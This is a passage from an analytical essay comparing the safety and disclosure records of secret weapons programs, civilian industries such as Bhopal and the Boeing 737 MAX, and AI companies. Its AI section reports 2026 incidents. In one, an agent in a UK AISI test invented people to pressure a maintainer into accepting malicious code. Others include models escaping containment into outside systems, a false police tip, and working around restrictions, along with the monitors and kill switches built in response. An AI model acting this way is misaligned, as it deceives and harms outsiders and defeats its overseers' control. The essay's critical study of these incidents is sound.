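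Agreement between Alibek and the historians is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the historians used his memoir as one of their sources. Nearly all the witnesses come from Biopreparat. The officers who ran the military side have mostly spoken about it only to deny that it was offensive, though Burgasov did describe the smallpox test. The military's archives remain closed. Historians therefore know least about the military side, which had the program's worst known accident.

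In 1992 Yeltsin ordered the offensive work to stop, but British and American officials doubted that it had. The Spectator (1993) obtained a private letter in which the two countries' foreign ministers told their Russian counterpart that they were still very concerned. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

### A rival that had stopped

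The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended briefings where the KGB told them that the United States had a secret biological weapons program and that the Soviet Union had to have one too. The claim about the American program was false. President Nixon had ended the program in November 1969, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters.

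The Soviet Union was therefore racing a country that had dropped out, as in the mistaken races that Belfield describes. In this case, though, the United States had announced that it was stopping and had let outsiders observe. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation around former weapons laboratories that the Americans were turning over to cancer research. He complained that the visit had been superficial.

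His suspicion had some basis. The conversion had hardly begun, and the buildings looked much as the Army had left them. The United States could also have moved the work to universities and drug companies, as some Soviet officials said it had. The idea would have seemed natural to them, since they were about to hide their own weapons research inside a civilian industry.

It is hard to tell how many people really believed the American program existed. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude, while military planners may have accepted them. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers had seen enough to know the truth. The mistaken belief lasted partly because it was useful to people who could have corrected it. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money for new weapons, and Smirnov and Ovchinnikov needed an American threat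 to win support for their plans.

Besides this belief, Zilinskas points to other reasons for the program, including fear of China, the ambitions of Soviet biologists and the hope of surprising the United States with weapons it didn't know about. The hope of surprise could have motivated the program even if no rival was building such weapons, so race pressure may have been as much an excuse for the program as a cause of it.

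Whatever the motive, the Soviet work continued for about 20 years after the Americans had stopped, with no deadline like the Manhattan Project's. When the spores escaped in 1979, the Soviet Union was not at war, and the ministry had been operating in the city for three decades. Stopping production for a few days would have done the country almost no harm. Someone at Compound 19 may still have been hurrying to meet a quota, but no evidence has emerged to settle the question.

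## The safety record of competing civilian industries

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Five years later, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 3,800 people almost at once and many more afterwards. Going by those two death tolls alone, the Soviet biological weapons program would look safer than the chemical industry.

But the chemical industry has thousands of plants, and the Soviet program had a few dozen sites. A fair comparison has to divide harm by a measure of activity, such as reactor-years, flights or doses of vaccine. The choice of measure matters. Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at MIT, calls deaths per passenger mile a "troubled statistic" (Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*). Most crashes happen near take-off or landing, so an airline could improve its figure by flying longer routes. Barnett prefers deaths per boarding, which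 measures a passenger's chance of dying on a given flight (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). The period also has to be long enough. Accidents killed seven of the four billion airline passengers who flew in 2017, but a single crash in October 2018 killed 189 people.

The industries compared should also pose similar hazards. Chemical plants, reactors and vaccine factories resemble the weapons plants because they can hurt bystanders. Airliners mostly endanger the people on board, so aviation is better evidence of how an industry learns from accidents than of how well it protects bystanders.

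Finally, the comparison is fair only if accidents on both sides are equally likely to become known. Passengers' families find out about a plane crash, but nobody outside Mayak could count its workers' radiation overdoses, so the weapons programs' known accidents are a minimum. The civilian record is biased in the opposite direction, because the disasters people remember are the worst from a huge number of plants and flights.

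The weapons programs also lack a good measure of activity, since no civilian industry makes anything comparable to bomb plutonium or weaponized anthrax. It is easier to compare whether managers knew of a danger, whom they told, and how quickly they corrected it.

### The Cutter vaccine

On April 12, 1955, American officials licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, the same day researchers declared it safe. Six companies had approval to make it. By April 25, officials had received reports of polio linked to the vaccine, and two days later Cutter Laboratories of California recalled its doses, according to DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site. The surgeon general halted all polio vaccination on May 8 while investigators looked for the cause.

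The manufacturers grew live virus and killed it with formaldehyde. In Cutter's vaccine, clumps of protein shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde, as Roos explains on History.com. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a book by the vaccine researcher Paul Offit, lists several failures that combined to cause the outbreak. Manufacturers did not fully understand how the killing step worked, and their tests could miss small amounts of live virus. One of the three strains in the vaccine was extremely virulent. Cutter had also switched to glass filters at one stage of production, a seemingly trivial change that had enormous consequences.

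About 120,000 doses of polio vaccine contained live virus, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. They led to 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, some of them among people who had caught polio from vaccinated children. That is about one case of severe paralysis for every 730 contaminated doses.

It is hard to blame competition for this. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent, because it had followed the official guidelines and released only lots that passed the recommended tests. Fear of polio gave the government its own reason to hurry. Having several manufacturers probably helped, since investigators could see that the cases clustered among people who had received one company's vaccine. Another account, also called *The Cutter Incident*, says the episode led to effective federal regulation of vaccines.

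### Bhopal

Competition played a clearer part at Bhopal. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant, and the Indian government owned 22 percent. At first the plant only mixed pesticides from imported chemicals, on a site that the city had zoned for light industry. Broughton (2005) writes in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* that competitive pressure led the firm to make the ingredients there too. One was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that heats up when it reacts with water.

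By 1984 Indian farmers were buying less pesticide, and the Bhopal plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. In July its managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale. They found no ready buyer, and the plant still had about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC) in a tank. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* reports that management had cut staff, training and maintenance at the plant, and that large German and Japanese companies would not store MIC in large tanks.

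On the night of December 2, about a ton of water got into the tank. The National Research Council's report on a similar American plant, *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), describes how one safeguard after another failed:

- The refrigeration unit, which would have slowed the reaction, was not working, because staff had drained its coolant for use elsewhere in the plant.
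- Operators had turned off the scrubber, which neutralizes escaping gas, three weeks earlier.
- The flare tower, which burns whatever gas gets past the scrubber, had been out of service for three months.
- The water curtain, the last defence, could not cope with so large a leak.

Some estimates put the deaths in the first few days as high as 10,000, with another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Local officials had known the plant had safety problems, but they didn't want to lose a large employer.

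In March 1985 Union Carbide said that water had caused the reaction at Bhopal and that someone might have put it there deliberately (Los Angeles Times, *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*). Its chairman, Warren Anderson, told reporters that the plant "should not have been operating" (Time). In December, Indian government scientists told Parliament that poor design and inadequate precautions had contributed to the disaster, according to a news report on the website of Sikh Heritage Education (1985). How the water got in remained in dispute.

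Union Carbide also kept information from the people treating the victims. *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, by the British safety regulator HSE, notes that hospitals did not know which gas had escaped or what it did. The company first recommended an antidote for cyanide and then withdrew the advice, although many patients responded well to the antidote. Broughton wrote that twenty years later the company still had not said exactly what was in the cloud. The doctors at Sverdlovsk had faced much the same problem, but Bhopal shows that it can also occur without military secrecy or state ownership.

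India passed an environmental protection law in 1986. The same year, the US Congress required companies to tell communities about hazardous chemicals nearby, partly because a leak at Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia had put about 100 people in hospital. In 1990 Congress set up an independent board to investigate chemical accidents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if the plane's angle to the airflow seemed too steep. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle sensors at a time. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set it off more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots lost control. On March 10, 2019, much the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

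The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It describes how Boeing tried to avoid a simulator training requirement that would have made the plane less attractive to airlines. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. That June a Boeing employee asked what would happen if a sensor failed, and an engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

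Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, when federal guidelines assumed four. The committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), adds that some Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf and failed to pass on safety concerns.

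After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots notices that did not mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted a reference to the system from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. But airlines pressed Boeing for more information, and on November 10 the company described MCAS to them. Newspapers were reporting on it two days later.

The publicity did not prevent the second crash. An FAA analysis in December predicted 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS, but the agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. China, Britain and many other countries then grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on March 13. The FAA did not let it carry passengers again until late 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors.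 Congress also tightened the rules for approving new aircraft.

### Why flying became safer

Flying became much safer, even with both MAX crashes included. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, one for every 1.3 million from 1988 to 1997, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk has fallen by about 7 percent a year, which halves it every decade.

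American airlines improved even faster. In another talk, Barnett (2019) says the FAA aimed in the late 1990s to cut the fatality rate by 80 percent by 2007. The risk of death per boarding fell by 98 percent, from 1 in 2.2 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 127 million in 2007–15.

Airlines had eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025, both more than in 2024, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Fatal accidents have still become rarer over the longer term, with one for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million a decade earlier (Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*).

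Airlines compete hard, and American deregulation is a partial test of whether competition makes them safer. In 1978 Congress began to phase out government control of fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in place. The world's airlines became about twice as safe in the following decade, as they did in later decades. More competition in the largest market didn't stop the improvement, but it isn't clear that it caused it.

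Differences between countries also suggest that something else matters more than competition. From 2018 to 2022, passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Airlines compete in both groups, and the safest includes China, whose biggest airlines are state-owned. Barnett suggests that technology, training, regulators and accident investigators explain much of the improvement in safety, though his research mainly measured the risk and did not test its causes.

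Competition can also reduce the money companies have to spend on safety. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Bhopal fits this pattern, because its managers were cutting costs at a failing plant, not racing to launch a product.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power became safer with little competition between its operators. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They decided the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The accident exposed the two million people living nearby to an average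 radiation dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray.

The accident at Three Mile Island was avoidable. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake but caught it in time. Nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned from this. The warning was missed even though nobody was keeping it secret, whereas Hanford's owners withheld what they knew about contamination to protect secrets.

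A presidential commission published its explanation of the Three Mile Island accident in October 1979. That December the power companies set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and hired a retired admiral from the Navy's reactor program to run it. INPO's teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The companies' chief executives learn how their plants rank against the others, but INPO doesn't make the grades public. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

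American power reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. They have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since the Three Mile Island accident without another meltdown. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

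Both sets of inspectors could still miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The commission had let the owner postpone the shutdown that would have exposed the damage sooner.

The power companies had an unusual reason to cooperate, because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one lab likewise harms every lab. But Gan's labs are racing for a prize, whereas most of the power companies were regional monopolies whose prices the states controlled, so they lost no customers by helping each other.

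Many plants later passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman compared these plants with those that stayed under price regulation, and found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. A plant earns nothing while it is shut down, so owners had a reason to avoid breakdowns. Strict inspection continued throughout, so her result doesn't show how competition would have affected safety without it.

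### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or inserting DNA from tumour-causing viruses. Researchers generally complied, even though laboratories were competing to publish first.

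In February 1975 about 140 people, including scientists from a dozen or so countries, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the dangers came to seem smaller.

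The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments shows that competing researchers can agree to stop before anyone gets hurt. But this pause was easy to accept, because it lasted only about seven months and came before there was an industry to object. Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded in 1976. We also don't know whether the pause prevented an accident, because the experiments may have been safe all along.

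Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting too, but an agreement among scientists who published their work could not restrain the secret weapons research at Biopreparat.

### Liability, investigators and customers

Lawsuits did not reliably make companies pay for the harm they caused. The jury that cleared Cutter of negligence still held it liable, because the company had implicitly promised a safe vaccine. Offit argues that this precedent nearly destroyed the American vaccine industry, and manufacturers stayed in business only because Congress later created a separate compensation scheme. Union Carbide paid too little for Bhopal. It settled for $470 million, its shares rose 7 percent on the news, and the families of the dead received $2,200 on average. At the rates American courts were awarding to people with asbestos disease, it would have paid more than $10 billion.

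Independent investigation has a better record. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but doesn't run airlines or approve aircraft, so it can criticize both the companies and the FAA. Other airlines can then fix a fault before it kills their passengers. Congress copied this model for the chemical accident board it created after Bhopal. The benefit depends on speed, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes the airlines' concern that late investigations are holding back improvements.

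Customers improved safety only when they knew enough to ask questions. Passengers could not have judged MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, and even the airlines that bought the plane didn't know the software existed. After a MAX crashed, the airlines could demand an explanation, and they got one in less than two weeks.

The Bhopal plant's customers were farmers, who had no reason to care whether its scrubber was on. Competition gave the company a reason to make its pesticide cheaply, but no comparable reason to protect the plant's neighbours, who were not customers and depended on officials for protection. People living near Hanford were in the same position, except that the government that might have protected them also owned the plant.

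### How soon the public learned the cause

| Case | Date | First substantial public explanation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter vaccine | April 1955 | Recall, April 1955 | About 2 weeks |
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | Presidential commission, October 1979 | 7 months |
| Bhopal | December 1984 | Company, March 1985; Indian government, December 1985 | 3.5 to 12 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | Boeing's message and press reports, November 2018 | 2 weeks |
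| Hanford iodine | Peak in 1945 | Government documents, 1986 | 41 years |
| Kyshtym explosion | September 1957 | Soviet government, 1989 | 32 years |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax | April 1979 | President Yeltsin, 1992 | 13 years |

The gap is large, but secret weapons work doesn't explain all of it. The Soviet government often concealed civilian accidents too, including airliner crashes, so Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk partly reflect Soviet censorship. Hanford is a better test of secrecy in a democracy. But the radioactive iodine released there was invisible and any harm it did was slow, whereas the four civilian accidents were sudden and had many witnesses.

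Asbestos is a closer civilian match for Hanford because it takes decades to make people ill. In 1935 the president of an American asbestos company wrote to a lawyer at a competitor that the less said about asbestos, the better off they would be. Lawyers for sick workers first obtained the correspondence in 1977. The companies were rivals, but neither gained by exposing a danger their products shared, and they kept quiet for about as long as Hanford did.

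Outsiders, however, could study the workers without the companies' permission. British investigators had documented the disease by 1930, and in 1964 the New York doctor Irving Selikoff published a widely read study of American insulation workers, 13 years before the letters came to light. No outside doctor could have studied the children near Hanford in this way, because nobody outside the program knew about the iodine.

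## The safety record of competing AI companies

AI companies are also partly secret. Outsiders can't study a company's unreleased models without its permission, whereas Irving Selikoff could study insulation workers without asking the asbestos companies. Most of the public evidence about AI companies' safety comes from the companies themselves or from reviewers they chose to let in. The best-documented failures involve models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but that may only be because these two disclosed more than their rivals.

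The companies' record is also much shorter than Hanford's or Mayak's, but the same questions apply: whether anyone looked for the dangers, who checked the conclusions, how soon the public found out, and whether the companies then changed their behavior.

### Tests that reached real people

The best-known incident happened in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, AISI had AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, try to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

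In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

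Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 percent). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so these rates are less informative than they look.

AISI's own choices contributed. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters, which was common practice in such tests. Faulty instructions in some runs made the exercise look impossible within its limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admitted it did not reconsider soon enough. It had no product to sell, so commercial competition doesn't directly explain its mistakes, though the companies' rapid progress may have helped make its precautions outdated.

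AISI researchers then reran the exercise in simulation to find out whether the model had understood what it was doing (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but weaker patterns.

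Newer Claude models attacked less often. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The reason could be better training, or it could be that the newer models are better at noticing a test, in which case the improvement might disappear outside tests.

The companies' own tests went wrong in similar ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Claude models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four separate tests, all built by the same Anthropic partner. The instructions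 said there was no internet connection, but there was one because somebody had misconfigured the tests.

The companies and AISI were at least looking for dangerous behaviour when they ran these tests. But like the hand-stacked plutonium experiments at Los Alamos, the tests created some of the danger they were meant to measure. The people at risk at Los Alamos were mostly in the room and knew about the danger, whereas the software maintainer had never heard of the exercise.

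### How soon anyone found out

| Incident | Happened | Operators noticed | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January 2026 | August | September 9 |
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | July | July 19 | July 21 |
| Agents act against outsiders in AISI's test | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | August 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July | Within about two months | October 9 |
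| OpenAI research model gets limited internet access | September 20 | September 20 | Late September |

The longest disclosure delay in the table is about eight months, compared with 41 years for Hanford's iodine releases. This comparison is biased in the companies' favor, because the table leaves out anything they are still hiding. An outsider who examined Hanford's public record in 1946 would also have found nothing wrong.

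How the incidents were discovered is better evidence. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, and disclosed three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while assembling files for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and found the January incident in them. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for Claude to review, and no other case as serious was found.

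Anthropic's search was thorough, and the company could have stopped at three cases. It found the fourth only because METR was about to receive the files, which shows that outside review can help even before the reviewer starts reading. The search's weakness is that Anthropic relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models, and a newer model could share an older one's blind spots.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case it described, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted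 little of anyone's time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

At least part of that delay occurred because Anthropic did not at first know what its model had done, whereas Hanford's managers knew what the plant was releasing and kept quiet. Failing to watch a system is a different fault from concealing what it does, and it can be fixed faster, by adding monitoring. But until somebody tells the people affected, the result for them is the same.

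AISI published its account a week after discovering the incident, which was fast for any institution, especially a government one. But Scientific American reports that AISI declined the magazine's interview requests and that the British government did not make staff available.

### What the reviewers could see

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models and has let METR criticize those reports since at least October 2025. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. That section relied partly on a survey about how Anthropic's models were being used, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

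METR had much more direct access to the evidence later in the year. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development, which matters for safety because if models improve twice as fast, each month of testing has to cover twice as much change.

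METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

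The public statement was not false, because 1.97 is below two, but it omitted how close Anthropic thought it was to two. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed, so it corrected its position without quite accepting that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

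The public can't check either side's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

The reason for the redactions is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing it would intensify the race that worries people. The Defense Department made a similar argument about Hanford's emission controls. But METR's staff saw the material, could publish their overall conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. Nobody in a comparable position was allowed into Hanford in the 1940s.

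METR's freedom still depends on what each company agrees to. In another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing. But the three reviewers had only Anthropic's own report to work from, and an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has some reason to be tactful.

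OpenAI's formal safety check is internal, as was the Atomic Energy Commission's supervision of its own plutonium works. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

### Staff who left

Employees have also provided information. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

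These are judgments about the companies in general, and neither man's resignation seems to have revealed a specific hidden danger. Robinson's judgment carries particular weight because he knew how OpenAI put its safety reports together. Both men could say publicly why they were leaving, unlike Joseph Rotblat when he left Los Alamos.

The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. His figure is more than 30,000 times the three-in-a-million limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Arthur Compton. The two numbers measure different things, since Hubinger was guessing about a decade of AI and Buck was writing about one bomb project. Even so, Hubinger gave his figure openly, and Anthropic is still building more capable models.

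### Pauses and stricter rules

OpenAI has interrupted its own work several times. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it let some staff use a model trained for very long tasks, saw kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and paused access. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It also adopted a new rule, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes. Automatic monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must stop the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

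About a month later, on September 20, containment failed again when an internal research model got limited internet access from a restricted training environment. The kill switch did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported on September 28. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of its own safety results. Customers might not have noticed the faults.

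The rules are now stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training runs have no live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new containment, much as Ord wished a red team had attacked the ignition calculation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape supposedly hardened systems, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is encouraging that OpenAI looked for these flaws and published them, though worrying that it found so many.

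OpenAI now thinks developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company describes full safety cases as a goal and admits how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by October it had suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

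Both companies therefore changed their conduct within weeks or months of an incident, under public scrutiny, whereas Hanford took about four years to control its iodine emissions. But the AI companies mostly acted after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI's first corrections did not prevent the second escape.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little through its restraint. Its two training pauses add up to less than four weeks, and the first covered only part of its training. It still had GPT-6 Astra on sale when it shelved the successor, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It was also short of computing power that September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training, because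 it can use the chips to serve customers, though there is no evidence that this influenced OpenAI's decision.

### Asking governments to set the pace

Company leaders say they would like to develop AI more slowly. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown the same month, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

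In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. OpenAI wants governments to "shift incentives" so that safety can keep up with capabilities.

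The theory of racing predicts that each company would accept a limit that bound everyone but won't adopt one alone, and this is what happened. METR's estimate is also consistent with the theory, since Anthropic was still speeding up while its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. But the leaders' statements are weaker evidence than the companies' conduct. Asking for a law doesn't restrict a company until the law passes, and blaming competitors is a convenient excuse for doing what it wanted to do anyway. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop alone for a week or two and remain a leading company, but no company has tried stopping for six months.

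David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that established companies want rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. This is plausible for risk assessments and outside testing, which cost a small lab proportionally more than a large one. It is much less plausible for the waiting period, because the delay would fall on the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The companies may well want both protection from newcomers and a slower race. Congress had given them neither by December 4, 2026, when the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of them law.

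## Whether haste, secrecy or state ownership caused the harm

Hanford, Mayak and the Soviet biological laboratories were all state-run and secret, and their builders believed they were racing a rival. Because each program had all three features, we can't tell from these cases which one caused the harm. Secret state programs that turned out well are more useful for separating the causes, and so are disasters in which one of the features was missing.

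### Two nuclear navies

The American and Soviet nuclear fleets come close to a controlled comparison. Both were state-owned and built to secret designs, and each country was trying to outdo the other.

American naval reactors had run for more than 7,600 reactor-years by the end of 2024, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the office responsible for them. NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds its ships, counts 273 reactor plants and 33 core designs. No American vessel has had a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment, according to the US Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

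These are the program's own figures, and their wording doesn't rule out minor accidents. In 2008, for example, the Navy disclosed that the submarine Houston had been leaking tiny amounts of radioactivity. A list of nuclear ship accidents from NKS, a Nordic nuclear safety body, includes a possible US Navy reactor accident in 1954. But the Navy would have struggled to hide a fatal reactor accident from the crew's families for 70 years.

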